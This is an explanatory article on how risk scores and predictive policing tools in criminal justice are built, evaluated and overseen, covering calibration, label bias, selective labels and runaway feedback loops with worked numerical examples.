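# Machine learning in criminal justice: why systems become hard to train and oversee, and how they come to discriminate

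## What systems are in use, and how does one produce a risk score?

Police forces, courts, prisons and probation services use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, release, supervise or search for. A model here is a rule, derived from past cases, that turns recorded facts into an output such as a number or a list of names. When a computer also finds much of the rule's form, the method is machine learning. Formal risk assessment is older than both statistical models and machine learning. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* traces it in the United States to at least the 1930s, when it relied on the judgment of psychologists, social workers and probation officers. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) cites research from the early 2000s in which 75% to 97% of American probation, parole and community corrections agencies used some risk assessment tool. *Risk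 assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that put the number of such tools worldwide above 200. Critics mainly complain that officials and defendants cannot properly check these tools, and that the tools burden ethnic minorities and the poor more than others.

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, be convicted again or miss court. Judges consult these scores when they set bail or pass sentence, parole boards when they consider release, and probation officers when they decide how closely to supervise someone. A wrong score can help keep a person in jail. Patrol forecasting programs such as PredPol and HunchLab, which Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes, estimate where crime is most likely. Police commanders send officers there, so the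 forecasts affect anyone who lives in or passes through the area. Face search takes an image, often a video frame, and returns photographs of people who look similar, so someone with no connection to a case can become a suspect. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. Atkinson and Casagrande report courtroom uses for them in transcribing and summarising conversations and in hiding references to race in prosecution files. If a model makes a mistake in this text, someone working on the case may later read it as fact.

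Researchers have studied risk scores more closely than the other tools, and many of the terms used to judge risk scores also apply to those tools. A made-up score shows where each term comes from.

### Building a score

Suppose a probation service wants to know which of its new clients are likely to reoffend. Its analysts pull the files of several thousand people who started probation some years ago. For each person, they write down a label, which is the recorded outcome the model will predict: 1 if police rearrested the person within two years, 0 if not. They also write down the input variables, which here are four yes-or-no facts the service knew on the first day of probation: whether the person was under 25, had another charge pending, had an earlier conviction, and had missed a court hearing in the past two years.

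Next they choose a form for the rule. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each input a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$z = -2.20 + 0.80\,(\text{under 25}) + 0.55\,(\text{pending charge}) + 0.45\,(\text{conviction}) + 0.40\,(\text{missed hearing})$$

$$\text{probability} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A computer, not the analysts, chose these weights by searching for the values that make the labels in the old files most probable. This search is called "training". For a client under 25 with a pending charge and an earlier conviction, z is −0.40 and the probability is 40%. Without the earlier conviction, the probability is 30%.

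To act on a probability, the service must first choose a threshold, or cut-off, which it sets at 40%. Clients who score at or above the threshold count as "high risk" and must report every week. This applies to the client with the conviction but not to the one without it.

Two years later the analysts check the score against 100 new clients, grouped by predicted probability to the nearest ten per cent.

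| Predicted probability | People | Rearrest within two years | No rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate is the share of the group with the outcome on record, here 30%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match recorded rates, and it is perfect in this table. For example, of the 20 people with a predicted risk of 40%, 8 (40%) were rearrested.

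Even a perfectly calibrated score misclassifies many people. Of the 40 people the threshold puts in the high-risk category, 22 were not rearrested. The false positive rate is the share of people who were not rearrested but were flagged, which is 22 out of 70, or 31%. The false negative rate is the share of people who were rearrested but were not flagged, which is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The service can change both rates by moving the threshold, without changing any weight in the formula. If it raises the threshold to 50%, the false positive rate falls to 14% and the false negative rate rises to 67%. If it lowers the threshold to 30%, the false positive rate becomes 51% and the false negative rate 20%.

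The data cannot determine the right threshold. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice normative rather than empirical. It depends on what happens to the people who score above the threshold. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be tolerable where a flag brings extra protection to a possible victim of domestic abuse, but intolerable where it keeps someone in custody before trial.

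Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a risk score works. At the 40% threshold, the invented score is correct for 66 of the 100 people, while a rule that never flagged anyone would be correct for 70.

For this reason, researchers usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The people in the table form 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one person with a rearrest and one without. The person with the rearrest has the higher score in 1,260 pairs, and the scores tie in 380. Counting each tie as half gives 1,450 out of 2,100, an AUC of 0.69.

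### Two real scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial tool, uses whole points rather than decimals. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine factors, all about age, the current charge or the person's record. The points go into separate totals for three outcomes: missing court, any new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6, and the total for violence becomes a flag that is present or absent. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different treatment in different counties. The developers started in 2013 with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but APPR notes that they could analyse only about half, because in the others the person had stayed in detention or the data were incomplete.

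COMPAS, a commercial suite of assessments from the company Northpointe (now equivant), is better known, largely because of a long dispute over whether its scores are fair to Black defendants. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes how the company built one of its pretrial scales. The training data covered 2,831 people facing felony charges in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released before trial at some point. The label counted either a missed court date or a new felony arrest as a failure, so a judge cannot tell from a high score which is more likely. The difference matters because a text-message reminder might prevent a missed court date but not a new arrest. The developers narrowed 38 candidate variables to eight, including pending charges, past failures to appear, history of drug abuse, employment status and length of time in the neighbourhood. They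 fitted the weights with a lasso survival model, which uses the time until a failure occurs and shrinks the weights towards zero to avoid fitting chance patterns in the sample too closely.

COMPAS reports risk scores as deciles, which are easy to misread. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that staff rank a person against a comparison population, the norm group, and divide the ranking into ten equal parts. A 4 means that about 60% of the norm group looks riskier and 30% less risky, not that the person has a 40% chance of offending. Scores of 8 to 10 count as high, so roughly three in ten members of the norm group are rated high risk, however many of them go on to offend. Northpointe warned that if the norm group consisted of very violent people, a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit organisation, has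 also warned that users such as judges may well mistake the steps on a scale for absolute levels of risk, evenly spaced from 0 to 100%.

### How accurate the scores are

The invented AUC of 0.69 is realistic, judging by the figures Dyevre and Shahvaroughi collect from earlier reviews. AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, and from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82 for nine sentencing instruments. Restricting the sentencing review to studies with more than 500 people narrowed its range to 0.57–0.75, so some of the extremes are probably small-sample noise. An older analysis of 68 studies in thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

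Opinions differ on whether that is good. Northpointe's guide describes 0.65 to 0.69 as "modest to moderate" and 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong". The company's *Official Response to Science Advances*, issued under the name equivant, treats 0.70 as an increasingly accepted standard. There is some reason to discount developers' figures. Kent and colleagues report that performance estimates are often inflated when a study's author has a financial stake in the tool. Testing a formula on the cases used to build it also inflates the result, even when the developer is honest. In the Kent County data, the pretrial scale reached 0.694, which fell to 0.673 after a correction for this effect using repeated random resamples.

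An AUC of 0.69 means rather little for one defendant. It describes how well the tool ranks pairs of people in which only one reoffends, and a judge never faces two people of whom exactly one is certain to reoffend. It also doesn't measure the level of risk. If every probability in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.69 because the order of the people would not change, but a person with a true risk of 40% would appear to have a risk of 20%. The judge needs to know how well the probabilities are calibrated, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report this. Even with that information, the score alone can only place the defendant in a group where rearrest is more or less common. Of the 20 people in the 40% row, 12 were not rearrested, and nothing in the four inputs separates them from the other 8, though the judge may know something that would.

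### Regression or machine learning?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments now in use appear to rest on classical statistics. The PSA adds up points, and its weights seem to come from a logistic regression with the results rounded to whole numbers. OASys, which probation services in England and Wales use, also draws on regression models, according to Kent and colleagues, and practitioners combine its scores with their own judgment.

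In classical regression, an analyst chooses the form of the rule in advance, and the computer estimates the weights. In the invented example, an earlier conviction adds 0.45 to every client's sum, whatever else is true of them. A random forest, the machine-learning method that comes up most often in this field, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits that the computer learns from a random portion of the cases. A conviction might then matter a great deal for a 40-year-old and hardly at all for a 20-year-old with charges pending, without anyone specifying that beforehand. But a random forest has no short list of weights that anyone could read.

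Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed tool of this sort, a random forest at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. Their search covered mainly the United States, and they missed at least HART, a random forest that police in Durham, England, used between 2018 and 2021. Still, such tools are rare. Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed 56 American studies and found that logistic regression was the most common method. They found no claim that any court uses deep learning, the many-layered networks behind today's language models, to score risk.

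One reason may be that the elaborate methods have shown no clear advantage here. The simulations that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review give mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older techniques. They suspect that the inputs are too few and too simple. Machine learning gains most on images, sound and text, where useful patterns are intricate, and a court file reduced to age, record and employment contains few such patterns. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reported that a simple linear predictor was as accurate as COMPAS. The company behind COMPAS objected that they had probably built and tested their predictor on the same sample, which would make it look more accurate than it was, as happened with the Kent County figure.

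Sources disagree about what kind of model COMPAS uses. Kent and colleagues state that it uses machine learning, citing a 2018 publication by two of the company's researchers, Brennan and Dieterich. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as close to a linear regression, relying on outside attempts to reconstruct it. The company's other documents support the regression account. Its 2012 guide calls each of the two main recidivism scales "a linear equation", and the pretrial documentation prints a weighted sum of eight terms. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report that Northpointe, replying to their criticism, described the model as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. Transforming the inputs allows the effect of age to be nonlinear, as Rudin and colleagues' analysis of Florida data had suggested.

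Some of the disagreement is about what counts as machine learning. Atkinson and Casagrande include logistic regression, and their definition covers COMPAS and most of the tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call classical. COMPAS is also a suite of more than forty scales with a separate scheme for sorting people into types, and Kent and colleagues do not specify which part they mean. For the scores that judges see, the evidence for a regression formula is much stronger, because it includes the formula's printed form.

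### What a person may be unable to oversee

If the typical risk score is a weighted sum, complexity alone cannot explain why people struggle to supervise it. The problem can lie in the model, its data or its use, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Even with all of a random forest's code, a reader may be unable to follow how it turns inputs into a score. The COMPAS pretrial scale is much simpler, with only eight inputs, but in 2019 the company made the scale's weights available only to licensed users and "stakeholders", so members of the public could not recompute a score even if they knew the inputs.

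Publishing a tool's full formula does not reveal every problem in the data behind it. The Kent County sample included no one who had stayed in jail throughout, and its records could miss felonies that unsupervised people committed outside the county. Neither gap is visible in the weights. Atkinson and Casagrande describe a purely data-driven American tool, the Static Risk Assessment, that gave people with murder convictions a lower risk score. People with these convictions rarely appeared in later arrest records, and the review's explanation is that many were still in prison. Anyone reading the formula could have noticed the odd score, but would have needed to know how the records were produced to explain it.

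Officials do not always use a score as its designers intended. Rudin and colleagues report that in Broward County, Florida, pretrial release decisions relied on a COMPAS score meant for parole. Inspecting either formula would not reveal this error. Outsiders may not know which counties use a tool. For example, equivant told the Stanford researchers that two California counties used its pretrial scale, but that its contracts forbade naming them. In Britain, police fill in a questionnaire called DASH with victims of domestic abuse. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation, but Kent and colleagues found that the resulting grades now determine who gets specialist help, which makes DASH a predictive tool in practice. In one study, officers' predictions from it did little better than chance. Kent and colleagues add that agencies often install risk tools where few staff, if any, have the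 skills to notice that a model has stopped working.

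## Why do police and court records not show a model who offends?

Nobody has a list of everyone who commits a crime. The label in a risk score comes from an official record, usually of an arrest or conviction, and an offence appears there only after several people have acted on it. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a funnel. A victim or witness must report the offence, or an officer must come across it, as often happens with drink-driving and drug possession. The officer may then make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning that leaves no record. Some suspects are never charged, and courts convict only some of those who are. Innocent people can also enter the funnel through mistaken or dishonest arrests.

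Many offences never enter police records because police never hear of them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites a US Justice Department estimate that police hear of fewer than half of violent crimes and an even smaller share of household property crimes. It also cites survey research suggesting that people who think poorly of their local police are less likely to report crimes they witness.

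If police missed the same share of offences in every group, a model trained on arrests would understate everyone's risk but could still rank people correctly. When the share differs between groups, the ranking is wrong too.

### Two groups that behave alike

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 300 people in each group offend within two years. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily, so they record half of that group's offenders but only a quarter of the second group's.

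| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend | 300 | 300 |
| Offenders on police records | 150 | 75 |
| Risk according to the records | 15% | 7.5% |
| Actual risk | 30% | 30% |

A model calibrated to these records rates the first group as twice as risky as the second. Testing it on new records from the same police force would not reveal the mistake, because the model would look perfectly calibrated and its AUC would be 0.59, apparently a little better than guessing. Measured against actual offending, its AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

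If the recording rates were known, dividing each recorded count by its rate would correct the distortion, since 150 ÷ ½ and 75 ÷ ¼ both equal 300. But the rates cannot be calculated from police records, because they depend on the offences police missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that researchers validating risk tools often give too little attention to how the outcomes they test against came to be recorded.

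Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome people care about. They cite two studies that found such gaps. One used surveys and fieldwork to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. The other used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that the chance of a ticket varied by neighbourhood even where drivers sped equally.

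Label bias can make an extra input variable harmful. Two people might each have two past arrests, but one lives where half of all offences lead to an arrest and the other where a quarter do. It takes four offences on average to collect two arrests in the first area, and eight in the second. If the area itself has little influence on behaviour, the person from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, and will probably offend less in future. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give that person the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested. If the score is used as a measure of crime, it ranks the two people in the wrong order.

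Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Let Y be actual offending, Y′ the recorded label, X the inputs already in the model and Z a candidate for inclusion. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives better predictions of actual offending whenever

$$\operatorname{sign}\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign}\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

This means that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z rises with arrests but falls with offending, or the reverse. An analyst can calculate the relationship with arrests from the records, but has to make an assumption about the relationship with offending. The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Because they could not observe offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. When the simulation made people arrested in heavily policed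 districts less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, a model that used only age and past arrests predicted the simulated crimes better than one that also used whether the arrest took place in such a district. When the simulation made them sufficiently more likely to offend, the model with the extra input predicted better. The county's data cannot show which assumption is true.

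Zilka and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem for tools in actual use. From arrest records in Harris County, Texas, they calculated four scores for 10,000 people: the PSA's two scores for new arrests, a pretrial score from Virginia, and OGRS3, a British reconviction scale. Among people of the same sex and a similar age and arrest record, Black people scored higher than White people by 0.5% to 2.8% of each scale's range. The researchers then used national surveys of drug users and crime victims to estimate how many offences had not led to an arrest, and spread these among the people in the sample. When they matched people on this estimated offending instead of on arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0% of the range.

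The larger figures are much less certain than the smaller ones, because the extra offences are simulated and national arrest rates may not apply to one Texas county. But the exercise shows how comparing people with equal arrest records can make a tool look fairer than it is.

### Records from unlawful policing

Uneven patrols would distort the records even if every officer were honest, and some records also come from periods of police misconduct. Richardson and colleagues identified 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under government investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. In nine, data from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the forecasts. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

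"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" uses the term "dirty data" to cover planted evidence, false arrests and manipulated statistics as well as the effects of prejudice. More than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers told researchers that pressure for lower crime figures had led some commanders to manipulate them. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which kept serious crimes out of the records. Some officers in the same department planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. A model trained on these records would underestimate serious crime and overestimate petty crime.

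Of the three case studies, Chicago most clearly connects such records to a forecast. The ACLU of Illinois analysed police stops from 2012 to 2014 and concluded that many were unlawful and that they fell disproportionately on Black residents. Richardson and colleagues found strong evidence that the city's predictive system used data from this kind of policing. In New Orleans, they judged it extremely likely, based on the police department's documented misconduct and later litigation, that some tainted data went into predictive policing, but too little information was public to establish how much. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the police misconduct was well documented, but there was little documentation of the forecasting tools. The county shared data or police resources with its neighbours, so its records could have affected forecasts elsewhere.

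An overlap in dates between bad police records and the use of forecasting software shows that the records were available, not that a vendor used them or that they changed where officers went. It is therefore good evidence of a risk, but much weaker evidence of harm from any particular forecast. Los Angeles police, for example, misrecorded 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light only in 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found nothing to confirm whether the faulty records went into the system.

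Vendors knew about the general problem. PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations from its forecasts, and HunchLab said that it tended to rely on calls from the public for "quality of life" offences. Richardson and colleagues reply that callers have prejudices too, and that officers still decide which incidents to record as crimes. Both points seem reasonable, though a 2018 National Academies report they cite treats racial bias in calls for service as an open question. Forecasts that rely on distorted records may also send officers back to the same streets, where the officers produce more records.

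### Are violent crimes and missed court dates better labels?

Researchers validating risk scores have taken an approach similar to the vendors', testing the scores only against arrests for violence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for doing so. Police have much less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports also roughly matches that of the people police arrest. And earlier studies had found that police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that biased arrests inflate the figures for Black people.

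Fogliato and colleagues then checked how often violent incidents known to police led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
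| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For these assaults and robberies, the records miss a larger share of Black offenders than of White offenders, which is the opposite of the usual worry that Black offenders are over-recorded. Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of simple assaults had a Black offender, and 26% led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% had a Black offender, and 54% led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A model trained on these arrests, with data that distinguished the two areas, would therefore rate someone in the Nashville area as about twice as risky as an equally violent person in Memphis.

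Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or residents with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also cannot isolate an effect of race, because the estimated effect changed in size, and even in direction, depending on which incidents the researchers included. The arrest rates are also probably too high, since they leave out crimes that police never heard about.

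Arrests for violent crime are a better label than drug arrests in one respect, because officers have less choice about making them, but they are not a neutral measure of violence. A model trained on them would badly understate the risk of sexual offending in particular, because only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest. Murder arrests come closest to a neutral measure, with a high arrest rate and a small racial gap. But murders made up only 9,181 of the 3.5 million incidents, too few to be much use for predicting what an ordinary defendant will do.

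Missed court dates are recorded more reliably than crimes. A court knows who was due to appear and who came, so it can record an absence without a patrol, a witness or an arrest. The record may not show whether the person fled or missed a bus, which limits what a judge should infer from it. It also can't show whether defendants held in jail would have come to court if they had been released.

### The defendants nobody could observe

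Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company on small loans. He could easily test a model on applicants it would have refused but loan officers had accepted, because the company had their repayment records. He could not test it on applicants it would have accepted but the officers had refused, because they never received loans.

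Bail works the same way. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300. A proposed model would also release 700, but it would decide differently for 200 people.

| Decision | People | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and model both release | 600 | 90 |
| Judges release, model detains | 100 | 50 |
| Judges detain, model releases | 100 | Unknown |
| Judges and model both detain | 200 | Unknown |

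The judges released 700 people, and 140 of them, or 20%, missed court. The model would have avoided 50 of those absences, but its total also depends on the 100 people in the third row. If all of them had come to court, the model's absence rate would be 90 out of 700, or 13%. If none had, it would be 190 out of 700, or 27%. The data alone therefore cannot show whether the model does better than the judges.

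One remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age, with the same charge and record. If 15% of those released defendants missed court, the model's rate is 105 out of 700, or 15%, clearly better than the judges'. But the judges had some reason to detain one person and release another who looked identical on paper. Perhaps the detained person told the court he would not be back, or had a gang tattoo, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's example of something a judge can see and a model cannot. If 60% of the detained group would in fact have missed court, the model's rate is 21%, slightly worse than the judges'. A judge's private impressions may also be worthless, in which case the similar released defendants are a fair guide.

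The same gap affects training. When a judge releases a defendant with a long record, the defendant may have had something in his favour that the file does not mention. A model trained only on released defendants will then underestimate the danger of a long record among defendants in general. Developers built both the PSA and the COMPAS pretrial scale from data on released defendants, so they could not use that data to rule out this error.

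### Using the difference between lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) partly gets round this problem by comparing judges in New York City, where court scheduling assigns cases more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70. Because the assignment is close to random, the two judges' defendants should be alike on average, including in ways that no file records. From the lenient judge's 90 releases, an algorithm can select the 20 people with the highest predicted risk as the ones to detain. That leaves 70 people released, as under the strict judge, and the outcomes for both groups are known. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 miss court than of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm has chosen better whom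 to detain.

The study's best-known results come from simulating a citywide policy that ranks defendants by predicted risk. The policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, but a city could not get both reductions in full. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that New York judges base release on whether a defendant is likely to fail to appear, and that "crime" in the headline figures mainly means missed court dates.

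That choice of outcome avoids much of the trouble with arrests. Random assignment would not have avoided it, because even a lenient judge's releases provide no data on offences that police never record. Comparing judges is also not enough for the simulation, because a citywide ranking would release some people whom judges had detained, and their outcomes have to be estimated. The algorithm was a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, so the results do not apply to the short points formulas that courts mostly use.

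Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalysed New York decisions from 2008 to 2013 and set out the assumptions behind the earlier comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges, so they had to assume that all judges weighed the harm of jail against the harm of a missed court date in the same way, that they did so for every kind of defendant, and that they did not differ in the private information they had. But a judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has small children at home may have judged the risk correctly and thought jail would do more harm. And if lenient judges release more people because they are better at reading them, a comparison with strict judges no longer isolates the algorithm's skill.

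Rambachan therefore tested each judge separately and allowed their values and private information to differ. He still needed some assumptions, because if every fact about a defendant could affect how much a judge minds detaining that person, or if the detained could have behaved in any way, no pattern of decisions would count as a mistake. He assumed, for example, that a judge's values might depend on a defendant's race but not on a history of missed court dates, which should matter only as evidence of risk. He then used the random assignment of cases to calculate the highest rate at which each group of detained defendants could have missed court. If a judge released one group that missed court more often than the maximum for another group of the same race that she detained, no hidden information or consistent set of values could explain her choices.

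At least 20% of the judges failed this test, and passing it does not prove that the others predicted well. The judges who failed made mistakes mainly on defendants whose records put them at very low or very high risk, because they responded too weakly to the difference between the two.

Rambachan also simulated handing decisions to an algorithm and scored the results by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. For the judges who made mistakes at the extremes, automating only the decisions there never did worse than the judges and improved the score by up to 20%. Automating all of those judges' decisions could improve the score or make it up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. Both percentages are worst-case figures, because nobody saw what the detained defendants would have done and Rambachan assumed the least favourable behaviour that the comparison between judges allowed.

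## Why can retraining make a system worse?

All the flaws described so far can exist in the records before anyone uses a model. Once police or probation officers act on a model's output, their actions change the records too. When developers then retrain the model, which means fitting it again to newer data, it partly learns the effects of its own earlier output. But they cannot avoid retraining, because an old model gradually stops matching the people it scores.

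### How patrol forecasts can feed on themselves

A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the data it learns from next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses an urn of coloured balls, a standard model in probability theory, to work out when patrol forecasts would enter such a loop.

A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each recorded crime in B. Every day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour. The mix of balls represents the model's current estimate of where crime happens, and adding a ball represents retraining the model slightly.

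Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime the officer finds is as likely to be in A as in B. If it is in A, two of the three balls are now red, so the next find has a two-thirds chance of being in A. If that one is in A too, the chance for the third is three-quarters. The first three finds all come from the same district half the time, twice as often as if the officer tossed a fair coin each day. The mix eventually settles, but where it settles depends on chance in the early finds. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, including nearly all red and nearly all black.

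Starting with more old records makes the result less random but no more accurate. If past patrols left 80 records from area A and 20 from area B, A will probably keep getting about 80% of the patrols, even though it has no more crime than B.

Unequal crime rates make things worse. Let a visit to A turn up a crime with probability λ_A and a visit to B with probability λ_B, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls. The chance that the next recorded crime is in A is

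$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

whereas A's true share of crime is λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). The extra terms n_A and n_B are there because past records decided where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference. If the rates are 10% and 11%, B should get 52% of the patrols and ends up with all of them.

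"Eventually" can be a very long time, because the urn never discards a ball and the old records slow the change. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B would typically get 90% of the patrols only after trillions of recorded crimes. Real forecasting programs, however, limit the influence of old records. PredPol, for example, gives older crimes less weight and trains on a limited period. Suppose a force makes 1,000 patrols a month and retrains its program every month on only the previous month's records, with the same rates of 10% and 11%.

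| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |

The first retraining gives the right answer, 52% (55 out of 105). Each later retraining makes the answer worse, because B's records now reflect its extra patrols as well as its slightly higher crime rate.

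Police also hear about crimes from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to their urn model, assuming that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate. The reports reduce the error in the estimate but don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula sends B 54% of patrols instead of 52% when the crime rates are 10% and 11%, and 82% instead of 75% when the rates are 10% and 30%. The error is larger when the districts differ more, which is also when a force has more to gain from forecasts.

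The proposed correction is to discard each record of a crime found by a patrol with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose 900 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 from each, matching their equal crime rates. The correction does not apply to residents' reports, since patrols did not produce them.

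A police force can apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in a simulation of two Oakland districts, one of which should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at that figure, but with the correction they fluctuated around 56.7%.

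To apply the correction, the force has to know which records came from patrols and where the patrols went. The correction also assumes that patrols are equally good at noticing crime in both districts. If officers in A write up minor offences that they would ignore in B, the filter counts the extra records as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail when records do not follow true crime rates, and there is good evidence that records often don't.

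### Simulated cities

PredPol's published algorithm comes from earthquake science. It treats a crime as something that makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here μ is an area's background rate, the t_i are the times of past recorded crimes, θ is the number of further crimes each one is expected to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Crimes that police never recorded do not affect the forecast.

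The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) summarises an experiment in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, where police had already recorded most of the city's drug crime. Lum and Isaac also used public health and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread much more widely. They had to assume that people commit drug offences where they live, which is more plausible for possession than for dealing. The company PredPol left drug offences out of its forecasts, so the experiment shows what could happen with such records, not what PredPol's customers received.

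A feedback loop can start even without biased records. *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation that scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells and used an aftershock model to decide each day where police should go. Sending more police to a cell increased the share of its crimes that were recorded. A loop was visible by the tenth simulated day, although cells differed in crime only by chance. Cells with a few extra crimes early on drew officers, and the crimes those officers recorded kept the cells at the top of the model's list.

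Chapman and colleagues argue that the choice of an aftershock model can create bias by itself, but their own checks suggest that the link between patrols and recorded crime matters at least as much. When police presence did not increase the number of crimes recorded, the model correctly classified the crimes as random background. When patrols only slightly increased an already high recording rate, no feedback loop formed. A run with lower crime counts, modelled on English police data, was inconclusive.

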